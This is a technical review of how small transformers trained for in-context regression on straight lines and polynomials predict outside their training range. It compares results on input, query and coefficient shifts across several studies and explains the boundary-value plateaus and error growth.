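# How small transformers trained on linear and smooth functions predict outside their training range

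## What is being trained, and what does "outside the training range" mean?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and computes an output at each position. Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, such as French words followed by their English translations, these models can often complete the next example correctly without any change to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is hard to study in large language models because it is unclear how the tasks they succeed at relate to what their training text contained.

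Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained small transformers from scratch on numbers instead of text. Each prompt lists pairs of an input x and a function value f(x), called context examples, followed by a new input, called the query. The model must predict the function value at the query. This task is called in-context regression. Because the experimenter chooses every function and input used in training, they know where the training data stop and can test the model's predictions beyond that point.

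### How training works

Training needs two probability distributions, one over functions and one over inputs. In the main experiment of Garg and colleagues, an input is a list of 20 numbers, a function is a weighted sum of those numbers, and all inputs and weights come from a standard normal distribution. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025), an input x is a single number, the functions are polynomials of degree 1 to 6, and the inputs and coefficients come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1.

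Take the straight-line case, f(x) = ax + b. The training program first draws the coefficients, say a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so that f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2. It then draws some inputs, say −0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.2, and computes the function at each. The prompt is the sequence

−0.6, −0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.65, −0.2

and the correct prediction is 0.1. The numbers 0.5 and 0.2 appear nowhere in the sequence, and neither does any statement that the function is a straight line.

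Training does not use only the last prediction. The model also has to predict −0.1 from the lone input −0.6, then 0.4 after one complete pair, and so on. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(M_\theta\big(x_1,f(x_1),\dots,x_i,f(x_i),x_{i+1}\big)-f(x_{i+1})\Big)^2\right]$$

where M is the model's prediction and the expectation runs over random functions and random inputs. One prompt therefore supplies a whole series of exercises with more and more context. The earliest ones have no exact solution. With no pairs to go on, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is simply the average function value, which is zero in this set-up.

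At every step the program generates 64 fresh prompts, measures the squared error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The usual run has 500,000 steps, so the model sees 32 million different functions. Garg and colleagues began with short prompts and only five active input coordinates and then increased both, which is called curriculum learning. This made training much faster, but in the 20-dimensional problem it made no qualitative difference to the finished model. Such a run took about seven hours on a single graphics card, which is why researchers in this area can train dozens of models to check one idea.

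In-context regression differs from ordinary curve fitting, where someone adjusts a neural network's weights until it reproduces data from one function. Those weights then encode that function, and a different function requires new training. In in-context regression, the same weights must work for every function in the class, and the network gets information about the particular function only from the prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, describe the procedure as "learning a learning algorithm" from data. The same set-up extends to curved functions. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) also uses one transformer to regress on any function from a broad class, without updating its parameters.

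The model predicts far more accurately than it could by storing the training functions and looking up the nearest one. Garg and colleagues estimated that the best match among 32 million stored functions would leave an error of about 0.2, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Their model's error was below 0.001 after 40 context examples. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions, for which lookup would give an error of about 0.5. It was nearly as accurate as the model trained on 32 million.

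When there are few enough training functions, a model can store them in its weights and fail on new ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the number of distinct linear functions from 4 to 2,048. In part of that range, their models fitted the training functions but failed on new ones, even from the same distribution. They call this in-weights learning. The experiments on extrapolation mostly avoid it by drawing a new function for every prompt.

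### The model

The standard model is a scaled-down version of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, a width of 256 and about 9.5 million weights. Goddard and colleagues instead used 10 layers and a width of 128, and Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 models with 1 to 18 layers.

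The embedding is a learned linear map that turns each number in the prompt into a vector of 256 numbers. Inputs and function values go through the same map. In the prompt above, 0.4 occurs once as an input and once as a function value, and only the position in the sequence distinguishes the two.

The residual stream is the vector at each position that passes through the transformer's layers. Each layer adds to this vector rather than replacing it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles about the internals of transformers, describes each layer as "reading" from the stream and "writing" back to it, both through linear projections.

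Attention is the step that moves information between positions. At the query position, each attention head computes a score for every position it can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and forms a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. With scores z₁, …, zₙ, the weight on position j is

$$a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{r=1}^{n} e^{z_r}}.$$

The context examples can influence the prediction for the query only through attention. A small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, follows each attention step and processes every position separately.

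LayerNorm rescales a vector by subtracting the mean of its 256 numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and offset to each number. Multiplying the incoming vector by ten therefore hardly changes the result. GPT-2-style models apply LayerNorm before every attention step and every MLP, and once more after the last layer. This final normalisation comes just before the readout, a learned linear map that turns the final vector at the query position into a single number, the prediction. Inside the layers, the residual stream can carry a vector's overall size past the LayerNorm steps, but nothing bypasses the final normalisation.

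### What counts as a good prediction

The natural point of comparison is least squares, the classical method for fitting a line or polynomial to data. For a line, it chooses the a and b that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\big(y_i-ax_i-b\big)^2.$$

When the data come from a line and contain no noise, the smallest possible value of this sum is zero, and two different inputs are enough to recover a and b exactly, apart from rounding. This holds whether the inputs lie near 0 or near 1,000.

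Researchers report errors in two forms. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of (prediction − true value)². The normalised version, NMSE, divides this by the average squared true value:

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-y)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[y^2\big]}.$$

A model that always outputs zero has an NMSE of exactly 1. MSE and NMSE can differ greatly in this field. For lines with a, b and x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average squared function value is 4/9. Making the coefficients ten times larger raises it to about 44. If a model's predictions were off by the same percentage in both cases, its MSE would rise a hundredfold and its NMSE would not change. This is one of several complications in reading the published error curves.

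The measured error also depends on which positions are scored. Garg and colleagues plot the error against the number of context examples. In their 2025 paper, Naim and colleagues average it over prompts of 41 inputs, leaving out the first n + 1 predictions for polynomials of degree n because the context cannot determine the function before then.

By these measures, the models do very well on the kind of data they were trained on. In 20 dimensions, least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples. The transformer of Garg and colleagues came close to this, with a normalised error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. For the one-dimensional polynomials, Naim and colleagues report an MSE of 0.000009 for straight lines, rising to about 0.0009 for degree 6.

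### Three ways to leave the training range

"Training range" can refer to the inputs, the coefficients, or the resulting function values. If a, b and x all lie between −1 and 1, then ax + b lies between −2 and 2. If all three lie between −5 and 5, then ax + b lies between −30 and 30, because 5 × 5 + 5 = 30.

When training data are drawn from a normal distribution, any value is possible, so "outside the range" can only mean "very rare in training". Garg and colleagues therefore marked on their plots the interval that contains the length of a random training input with probability 0.99.

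A test can therefore leave the training range in different ways. The table shows one example of each for a model trained with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1.

| Test | Context examples (x, f(x)) | Query | True value | What is outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift, f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2 | (−0.6, −0.1), (0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Input shift, same f | (−2.4, −1.0), (1.8, 1.1) | 2.8 | 1.6 | All the inputs |
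| Query shift, same f | (−0.6, −0.1), (0.4, 0.4) | 2.8 | 1.6 | The query |
| Coefficient shift, f(x) = 5x + 2 | (−0.6, −1.0), (0.4, 4.0) | −0.2 | 1.0 | The coefficients and the context value 4.0 |

In an input shift, the context inputs and the query both come from a different or wider distribution than in training. Garg and colleagues did this by multiplying all prompt inputs by 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3. In one experiment, Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tested it on inputs between −1 and 0, which changes the sign of the inputs but not the range of their sizes.

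A query shift moves only the query and keeps the context unchanged. Of the three tests, it is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by extrapolation. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) includes a test of this type, with ordinary context examples and a query from a normal distribution three times as wide. The test can also hold one context fixed and slide the query along the axis. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) does this with 50 context pairs and 100 evenly spaced queries from −4 to 4, and plots the predictions against the least-squares line. The resulting curve shows the function the model has, in effect, fitted to the context.

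In a coefficient shift, the inputs stay where they were and the function becomes steeper or higher. The query in the last row of the table is −0.2, which lies between the two context inputs, so the model only has to interpolate on the x-axis, but the size of the y-values is new. Since 5x + 2 is ten times 0.5x + 0.2, the last row is the first row with every function value multiplied by ten. Least squares is scale equivariant, which means that multiplying all the context values by some number multiplies the prediction by the same number. For a model with this property, the last row would be no harder than the first.

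Many of the main results in this literature come from coefficient shifts. For its main error curves, the 2025 paper by Naim and colleagues keeps the inputs between −1 and 1 and widens the coefficient range to ±σ, with σ up to 10. For its main table, the 2024 paper by Naim and colleagues also keeps the inputs at their training scale and draws the coefficients from increasingly wide normal distributions. These results are informative, but they don't measure what happens as x increases beyond its training range.

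They are also averages over cases inside and outside the training range. With uniform coefficients and σ = 5, 4% of functions still have both coefficients inside the training range, and about 40% of function values fall between −2 and 2.

Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues' covariate, query and task shifts correspond roughly to input, query and coefficient shifts, but their "task shift" also covers noisy and nonlinear data. Goddard and colleagues mainly studied a different shift, in which the function's weight vector changes direction but not length. Their training functions have weight vectors of length 1 that point within some angle of a fixed direction, and most of their test functions have weight vectors of the same length that point elsewhere.

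### Two standards of success

Whether a model counts as able to do in-context regression depends on which of these tests it has to pass. Naim and colleagues' 2024 paper separated two standards that earlier work had tended to treat as one, and the 2025 paper formally defines both.

Matched-distribution learning (ICL1 in their notation) requires accurate predictions when the test function, the context inputs and the query all come from the training distributions. The prediction must be within a fixed tolerance ε of the true value once the context has enough examples to determine the function. Garg and colleagues started from a slightly weaker criterion, which requires only that the error be small on average.

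Distribution-independent learning (ICL2) requires the prediction to be within ε of the function's true value for every function in the class, every query where the function is defined, and every set of context examples that determines the function. Least squares meets this standard for lines, and polynomial regression meets it for polynomials.

The 2024 version of the stronger standard required the model to work out the parameters a and b from the data, which is a claim about what happens inside the model. The 2025 definition concerns only the predictions, so it can be tested without examining the model's internals.

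Distribution-independent learning is a very demanding standard. A model that was accurate up to a hundred times its training range and then failed would not meet it, and neither would a model that failed just outside that range. Plots of error against the scale factor σ are therefore more useful than a plain verdict of "fails ICL2", which gives little information about how far a model's accuracy extends. Accuracy on new data from the training distribution is weak evidence that a model has learned a general method. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that any ordinary supervised model can also do well on such data.

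The stronger standard also differs from the training objective, which involves only the training distribution. Goddard and colleagues make this difference precise for their restricted set of directions. The predictor with the lowest possible expected error on the training distribution uses a weighted average of the weight vectors that could have occurred in training. If a function's weight vector points in a very different direction, the predictor can at best get near the closest permitted vector. A model could therefore minimise the training objective and still fail the distribution-independent standard. Some of their trained transformers predicted better outside the training directions than this theoretical optimum, which means that they had not converged to it.

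### When do the examples determine the answer?

A wrong prediction should not count as a failure if the context does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Identifiability is the question of whether the data fit only one function in the class, and for the simplest classes it has a clear answer.

Two noiseless points with different inputs determine a straight line everywhere. For example, the line through (−0.6, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) has slope 0.5 and intercept 0.2, so its value at x = 100 is 50.2. Similarly, n + 1 points with distinct inputs determine a polynomial of degree at most n. If two such polynomials agreed at all n + 1 points, their difference would have degree at most n and n + 1 zeros, which is possible only if the difference is zero everywhere. To determine one of the 20-dimensional linear functions of Garg and colleagues, the context must include 20 linearly independent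 inputs, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

With fewer examples, the context does not determine the answer to some queries. Garg and colleagues also tested this case, with queries at right angles to every context input, about which the context contains no information. The best possible prediction is then zero, which gives a normalised error of 1, and their model's error was close to that.

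Extrapolation can be hard even when the function is identifiable, because small errors grow outside the training range. Suppose a fitting procedure returns a polynomial that is within 0.01 of the true one everywhere between −1 and 1. By a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials, its error at x = 2 can be as large as 0.02 for a straight line, 0.26 for a cubic and 13.5 for degree 6. Since the trained transformers are slightly inexact even inside the range, some loss of accuracy beyond it would be unsurprising for the higher degrees, even if they were fitting polynomials internally. For straight lines, error growth would explain little, if any, of the loss, because the maximum error only doubles by x = 2.

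By contrast, a function that is only required to be smooth can have any value at a point outside the interval from −1 to 1, even if we know all its values inside the interval and not just 40 of them. For example, the function h that equals 0 for x ≤ 1 and e^(−1/(x−1)) for x > 1 has derivatives of every order, including at x = 1, where they are all zero. Adding a multiple of h to any smooth function f gives another smooth function that agrees with f between −1 and 1, and we can choose the multiple to give the new function any value at x = 2.

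Testing extrapolation on curved functions therefore makes sense only if the functions come from a narrower class. For instance, if every function has the form A sin x + B cos x, its values at two distinct points between −1 and 1 determine A and B.

The same difficulty affects straight lines, but at the level of the function class. Two points determine a line only if we assume the function is a line, and the transformer has to learn that assumption from its training data. Consider a second class of functions that are straight between −1 and 1 and flat everywhere else. If training inputs were confined to that interval, prompts from this class would be identical to prompts from ordinary lines. The training data therefore cannot determine what a model should predict for a query at x = 3. Its prediction there must come from the architecture and the way training adjusts the weights.

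## How well do trained models predict linear functions outside the range?

Two studies reached different conclusions about whether transformers learn linear regression, but their measurements conflict much less than those conclusions suggest. In the first tests, in 2022, Garg and colleagues trained a model on 20-dimensional linear functions and gave it prompts unlike those in training. They found its performance "quite robust" and concluded that it had learned linear regression "with some generality". In 2024, Naim and colleagues tested similar models on linear functions of a single input and concluded that the models do not use linear regression at all.

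### The early evidence for robustness

Garg and colleagues first kept the context examples fixed and moved only the query away from the origin in a random direction. With 20 or 40 examples in the context, the predictions followed the true function closely until the query was much farther from the origin than a typical training input. Near ordinary queries, the direction in which the prediction rose fastest matched the true weight vector almost perfectly. When the researchers multiplied the query by a constant, the error grew little up to a factor of 2 and rose slowly after that. Shrinking the query, even to one sixteenth of its original size, did little harm.

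They also tested whether the model needs context examples close to the query. All the context inputs came from one orthant, the 20-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant, where each coordinate keeps the same sign. The query could come from anywhere, so it almost always fell in a different orthant. After 40 examples the error was 0.004, about seven times the 0.0006 on ordinary prompts but still small compared with the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A method that looked up the nearest examples would have done far worse.

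Two further tests changed the shape of the input distribution but not its overall size. When the inputs varied in only 10 of the 20 dimensions, the model was about as accurate as before, with an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, with the largest variance 400 times the smallest, the model matched least squares for the first 10 examples, but then its error stopped falling.

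In the last test, Garg and colleagues multiplied either the function's weights (a coefficient shift) or all the inputs (an input shift) by a constant, and measured the error after 40 examples. They divide the squared error by 20, the average squared function value in training. Tripling the function values therefore raises the score for always predicting zero from 1 to 9, so the table also shows each error as a fraction of that score.

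| Factor | Weights scaled: error | As a fraction of predicting zero | Inputs scaled: error | As a fraction of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.011 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.043 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.003 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Tripling the weights has the same effect on the function values as tripling the inputs, because (3w)·x = w·(3x). But the error was about 20 times higher when the inputs were tripled, so large function values can't explain most of that error. The relative error was even higher when the inputs were shrunk to a third, and the model would have done better by always predicting zero.

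This may be because doubling a typical input or shrinking it to a third takes it outside the usual range of lengths in the training data. Normally distributed inputs in 20 dimensions have a typical length of about 4.5, and 99% have lengths between 2.7 and 6.3. Doubling a typical input gives a length of about 9, which only about four training inputs in a billion reach. Shrinking it to a third gives a length of 1.5, and only about three in ten million are that short.

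Function values, by contrast, cluster around zero, so small ones are common, and about one training value in 200 is as large as a typical value after tripling. The model receives only these function values, not the weights that produce them. Scaling the weights therefore gives it individual values of sizes that occurred in training, although training did not include whole prompts of large values.

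The figures for scaled inputs are also less certain than the others. When Garg and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the error under input scaling varied widely between runs, even with 10-dimensional inputs.

Other early evidence compared transformers with gradient descent, a method that improves a fit through repeated small corrections. In an appendix, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) scales the inputs or the weights and measures the errors of the transformer and gradient descent. The two behaved very similarly, although the match became somewhat worse for deeper models. A transformer can match gradient descent and still be inaccurate, because gradient descent with a step size tuned for one input scale can go badly wrong at another.

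Later work did not find the same agreement. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 examples and five-dimensional inputs. The test changed the distribution of the function values but kept the relevant properties of the inputs the same. Gradient descent was much more robust to this change than the transformer.

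### Straight lines and larger shifts

Naim and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem to f(x) = ax + b, with a single number as input. For the main comparison, they drew a, b and x from a standard normal distribution during training. For testing, they widened only the distribution of a and b, to a standard deviation σ of up to 10. Each test used 100 functions with 64 prompts per function, and every model received the same functions and inputs.

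The 12-layer model's mean squared error was close to zero at σ = 1 and σ = 2, then rose to 0.3 at σ = 3, 2.9 at σ = 5 and 73.5 at σ = 10. Some of this increase reflects larger function values, since always predicting zero would give errors of 19.2, 52.2 and 199.3 at σ = 3, 5 and 10. Relative to that baseline, the model's error rose from 1.6% to 5.6% to 37%.

Outside the training range, a much cruder method does better than the transformer. Naim and colleagues tested a rule that averages the function values of the three context inputs closest to the query, without using the fact that the function is a straight line. Inside the training range, at σ = 1, the rule had an error of 0.03, clearly worse than the transformer's. At σ = 3 it was slightly better than the transformer, and at σ = 10 its error was 4.0, about one-eighteenth of the transformer's.

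Averaging nearby values works in this test because the query usually lies among the context inputs and the rule works equally well at any vertical scale. The transformer's errors here therefore have little to do with the difficulty of extending a line beyond the data. Its predictions were far off even though it had nearby examples with approximately the right answer. In 20 dimensions the same kind of rule performs poorly, because even the nearest examples are usually far from the query.

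### Boundary values

Plots of single functions show what the errors look like. Naim and colleagues trained one model on functions f(x) = ax + b, with a, b and x drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, so no function value in training could exceed 30 in absolute value. They then tested it on f(x) = 9x. The slope of 9 is outside the training range, and the function reaches 30 at about x = 3.33, which is well within the range of training inputs.

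The model's predictions followed the line where the line's values were between about −30 and 30. Outside that range the predictions levelled off, near 30 for higher values and near −30 for lower ones. Naim and colleagues call these two levels boundary values. For functions whose values went far beyond this range, such as f(x) = 40x + 40, the predictions could become erratic, and the paper describes them as random values between the two boundaries. Because a trained transformer always gives the same output for the same prompt, "random" here can only mean that the predictions had no visible relation to the true values. How long the predictions stayed level before becoming erratic differed between models.

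All the models Naim and colleagues tested had boundary values, including models without MLP layers. Predictions levelled off even when the training data were normally distributed, which puts no upper limit on function values. On f(x) = 10x, the 12-layer model's predictions stopped at about ±13.7 and a smaller model's at about ±12. Fewer than one in a million training values would have been larger than 13.7, so this level is close to the edge of the training data. Naim and colleagues therefore suggested that models memorise the extremes of their training data, although later work points to other causes.

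Predictions also level off when the context stays ordinary and only the query moves far outside the training range, but the levels can be quite different. Naim and colleagues' later paper on polynomials reports these levels for models that use small MLPs instead of linear maps to read in numbers and produce predictions. For straight lines, with training values between −2 and 2, the predictions settled at −0.39 for large positive queries and at 0.15 for large negative ones. These limits did not depend on the context examples.

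Given examples of f(x) = x, the predictions of a model like this must rise correctly inside the training range, then fall and level off slightly below zero as x grows, rather than stay at the highest value it can produce. Given examples of f(x) = −x, they would approach the same level. The name "boundary value" fits the plateaus near ±30 better than it fits a level slightly below zero, which is well inside the range of values the model can produce.

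### How fast the error grows

The paper on polynomials also has the most precise measurements of how models predict straight lines whose coefficients fall outside the training range. The models were trained on inputs and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then tested with only the coefficient range widened, to ±σ. The first three columns of the table below give the measured results for the 12-layer model.

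| σ | MSE | NMSE | Lowest possible MSE for predictions between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 26.0 |

Naim and colleagues call this a "cliff-shaped collapse". Between σ = 1 and σ = 2, the MSE rises by a factor of more than 4,000. The factor is so large mostly because the error at σ = 1 is tiny, and at σ = 2 the error is still only 2% of the average squared function value. By σ = 5 it reaches 37%, which is a serious loss of accuracy.

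The last column is a calculation, not a measurement. Suppose a predictor knows the line exactly but can't output anything above 2 or below −2, the largest and smallest function values in training. Its best strategy is to give the correct value when that lies between the limits and the nearest limit when it doesn't. The expected squared error of this strategy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(|ax+b|-2,\,0)^2\big],$$

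with a and b uniform between −σ and σ and x uniform between −1 and 1.

The transformer's measured error is close to this minimum at every σ, and the two differ by about 4% at σ = 10. This suggests that levelling off near ±2 would be enough to produce an average error of this size, even in a model that otherwise fitted lines well. It doesn't prove that the transformer works that way, because different patterns of error can have the same average. The context in these tests also contains function values that the model never saw in training, and these could distort its predictions even where the correct answer is small.

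### Failure without larger numbers

Limits on the output can't explain every failure. Naim and colleagues trained a model on inputs between 0 and 1, and it was accurate on that interval. Its accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the test inputs moved into the interval from −1 to 0, even though these inputs were no larger in magnitude.

If the coefficients were symmetric around zero, as in the main experiments, the distribution of function values didn't change either. The line ax + b at −0.4 has the same value as the line −ax + b at 0.4, and both lines are equally likely in training. The model would also have seen many negative numbers during training, but only as function values. Negative inputs were new, though they would make little difference to a person who knew the formula for a line.

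In a related test, Naim and colleagues trained on inputs between 0 and 1, with coefficients either from −1 to 0 or from 1 to 2. They then tested the function f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5, whose coefficients both fall within the training ranges, and gradually moved the inputs out of the training interval. The predictions were accurate at first and failed abruptly once the inputs reached the region that training had not covered. They take this as a sign that the model relies on recognising sequences similar to those in training. The experiment shows that a familiar function isn't enough for accurate predictions, but a model that had learned a genuine fitting procedure could also fail this way if the procedure worked only for certain kinds of input.

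They also widened the ranges of inputs and coefficients together and mapped the error for each combination. They used separate models for lines, quadratics and cubics. Accuracy fell under either kind of shift. The maps are harder to interpret than the single-shift tests because they show the logarithm of the raw MSE. For lines, widening both ranges from ±1 to ±5 multiplies the average squared function value by 175, so part of the rise in error towards the far corner of the map is due only to larger function values.

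### Why the two groups reached different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from how far outside the training range each group tested. Garg and colleagues stopped at a factor of 3, while Naim and colleagues continued to 10. At a factor of 3 under coefficient shift, the 20-dimensional model's error was 0.3% of the error from always predicting zero, and the one-dimensional model trained on normally distributed data had 1.6%. Based on these two numbers alone, both models would probably seem fairly robust. The large errors in the 2024 results appear at larger factors, where Garg and colleagues did not test the effect of scaling the weights.

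The training distribution also matters, because it affects how severe a shift a given factor produces. For the one-dimensional model with uniform training data, the relative error at a factor of 3 was already 15%. About 36% of the function values in that test are larger than anything the training data could contain. In the 20-dimensional test with tripled weights, very few values exceed the largest ones seen in training, because normal distributions occasionally produce extreme values and a training run includes more than a billion function values.

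Doubling the inputs takes a model further outside its training range when there are more dimensions. With a single input drawn from a standard normal distribution, doubling is a minor change, since about 5% of training inputs already have an absolute value above 2. With 20 such inputs, doubling all of them produces a combination the model has practically never seen. This makes it more impressive that Garg and colleagues' model had a relative error of only about 1% after doubling. Scaling factors of 2 or 3 are therefore not directly comparable across papers, and the probability of such an input in training is a better guide to how far a test goes outside the training range.

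The papers differ in tone partly because they scale different quantities, but taking this into account makes their disagreement look larger. The main curves of Naim and colleagues come from scaling the coefficients, which Garg and colleagues found to be the least harmful kind of scaling. Apart from the combined maps and the experiments with negative inputs, the later papers focus less on input scaling, which was the most harmful kind in 2022.

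Naim and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement with Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, who reported that changing the distribution of functions does not reduce accuracy. They point out that Zhang and colleagues studied a simplified transformer with linear attention, trained from a special starting point. Standard transformers with ordinary attention lost accuracy quickly under the same kind of shift.

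Finally, the two groups judged their models by different standards. Garg and colleagues tested whether the model was still doing something like regression on unfamiliar prompts by comparing its errors with those of least squares and simpler methods. They reported that scaling the inputs by 3 made the model clearly less accurate. Naim and colleagues asked whether the model met the distribution-independent standard, which allows no loss of accuracy at any scale. The 2022 model also fails that standard, while the one-dimensional models at σ = 2 would pass the 2022 one.

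### A comparison in ten dimensions

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) found both patterns in the same models. They trained transformers of the type used by Garg and colleagues on linear functions with 10-dimensional, normally distributed inputs. At test time they moved the centre of the distribution for both the context inputs and the query from 0 to 2 in every coordinate (a "mild" shift) or to 4 (a "severe" shift).

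Ahuja and Lopez-Paz centred their tests on prompts that almost never occur in training, because two models with nearly the same training error can behave very differently on them. When the weights are normally distributed and there is no noise, the predictor with the lowest expected error is least squares, choosing the smallest weight vector when several fit. This holds for every prompt that training could produce, which includes inputs of any size when the inputs are normally distributed. The training objective therefore favours the right answer in principle even far from the origin, but prompts there are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the training error.

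They compared the transformers with a simpler network that they built for the task. It applies the same MLP to every context pair, averages the results, and passes the average and the query through further MLPs. The order of the examples therefore doesn't affect the prediction, which suits a problem where order carries no information. They tested two transformers and five versions of this network, 4 to 26 layers deep.

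On ordinary prompts, both the transformers and the simpler networks learned from the examples, and the transformers came closer to least squares. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually, while the simpler networks became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither made useful predictions from the context. The results were similar when Ahuja and Lopez-Paz added noise to the function values.

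Input length gives a rough way to compare these shifts with the earlier ones. The typical input has length 3.2 in training, 7.1 under the mild shift and 13 under the severe one, so the inputs become about 2.2 and 4.1 times as long. The gradual loss of accuracy under the mild shift and the failure under the severe one broadly fit the 2022 results, where the error rose steeply between factors of 2 and 3. The comparison is only approximate because moving the centre also makes all the inputs point in similar directions, which resembles the uneven variance on which the model of Garg and colleagues had already performed poorly.

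Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that the models' ranking on ordinary prompts did not predict their ranking under shift, either among the transformers or among the simpler networks. The model with the lowest error on the training distribution therefore may not be the one that extrapolates best.

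## What happens with polynomials, sine waves and other smooth functions?

Tests on straight lines can change the slope, the height or the inputs, and most of these changes also put larger numbers in the prompt. With curved functions, researchers can also raise the degree of a polynomial, increase the frequency of a wave or add two familiar functions together, and some of these tests keep the inputs and function values at ordinary sizes. Most of these experiments use narrower classes than smooth functions in general, such as polynomials of a fixed degree, because smoothness alone allows a function to take any value outside the interval where it is known.

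### Polynomials of degree 2 to 6

For polynomials, Naim and colleagues trained a separate 12-layer model for each degree from 1 to 6. As with straight lines, they trained on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened only the coefficient range, to ±σ, for testing. The last column of the table is a calculation of the MSE that a scale-equivariant method would have at σ = 10 if its error at σ = 1 were the same as the transformer's.

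| Degree | MSE, σ = 1 | MSE, σ = 5 | MSE, σ = 10 | NMSE, σ = 10 | Scale-equivariant method, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 4.3 | 27.1 | 0.65 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 5.3 | 32.0 | 0.68 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.00018 | 3.7 | 29.0 | 0.53 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.00038 | 3.7 | 31.5 | 0.53 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.00064 | 3.5 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.064 |
| 6 | 0.00091 | 4.4 | 37.7 | 0.60 | 0.091 |

All six models are very accurate inside the training range, although the error for degree 6 is 100 times the error for lines. At σ = 10, the errors are all between 27 and 38, so the largest is only 1.4 times the smallest.

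This is odd for a regression method. Widening the coefficient range from ±1 to ±10 makes the test functions ten times as large, so a scale-equivariant method's MSE would grow 100-fold. Its error on degree-6 polynomials would still be 100 times its error on lines, and both would stay below 0.1.

Naim and colleagues argue that the error of a regression algorithm under shift should depend mainly on whether the examples determine the function, whether the algorithm assumes the right class of functions, and how well conditioned the problem is. Conditioning describes how strongly small errors in the data affect the solution, and it gets much worse as the degree rises. For polynomials written in powers of x, with inputs between −1 and 1, the condition number of the least-squares problem is 3 for lines and about 10,000 for degree 6. The number of steps gradient descent needs is roughly proportional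 to the condition number. A transformer that imitated gradient descent with a limited number of layers should therefore do far worse on degree 6 than on lines, at every σ.

The error curves are probably so similar because the functions are of similar size. When x lies between −1 and 1, the higher powers of x add little on average. At σ = 10 the average squared function value is 44 for lines and 65 for degree 6, so even a model that always predicted zero would have similar error curves across degrees. When predictions are far too small, the average error mostly reflects the size of the function and hides differences in the quality of the fit. The similar curves are good evidence that the models are not scale equivariant, but they give little information about what the models do instead.

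For the higher degrees, a cap on predictions at the largest function value in training would not explain the whole error. With straight lines, the measured error was close to the lowest possible under such a cap. For degree 6, the largest value is 7, and a rough calculation puts the lowest possible error at σ = 10 at about 14, well below the measured 37.7. However, function values above 5 occur only a few times per million in training, so the model was trained on almost no values of that size. If levelling off causes most of the error, the predictions must level off well below 7.

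When only the query moves far away, the predictions do level off at small values, at least in the variant with small MLPs at the input and output. For degree 2, they settled at −0.48 for large positive queries and at 0.23 for large negative ones. For degree 4 the two levels were −1.13 and 2.04, and for degree 6 they were −0.46 and 0.48. A polynomial of even degree has the same sign far to the left and far to the right. The model's two levels have opposite signs at every degree from 1 to 6, so for even degrees they don't match even this basic feature of the shape. Under coefficient shift, the variant was about as inaccurate as the standard models, with errors between 28 and 31 at σ = 10.

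### Training on several degrees

Naim and colleagues also tested whether a model extrapolates better after training on more than one degree. They compared a model trained only on degree 5 with three others:

- one trained on degrees 1 to 5 in order, for 100,000 steps each
- one trained on degrees 1, 3 and 5, for about 167,000 steps each
- one trained on degrees 1 and 9, for 250,000 steps each

They tested these models on degrees 1 to 8, again with coefficients up to ten times the training range.

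Skipping degrees in training sometimes helped. The models trained on degrees 1, 3 and 5 or on degrees 1 and 9 had lower errors under coefficient shift on some of the degrees in between. All the models still did poorly on polynomials of a higher degree than any in training, and error still rose at larger σ under every schedule.

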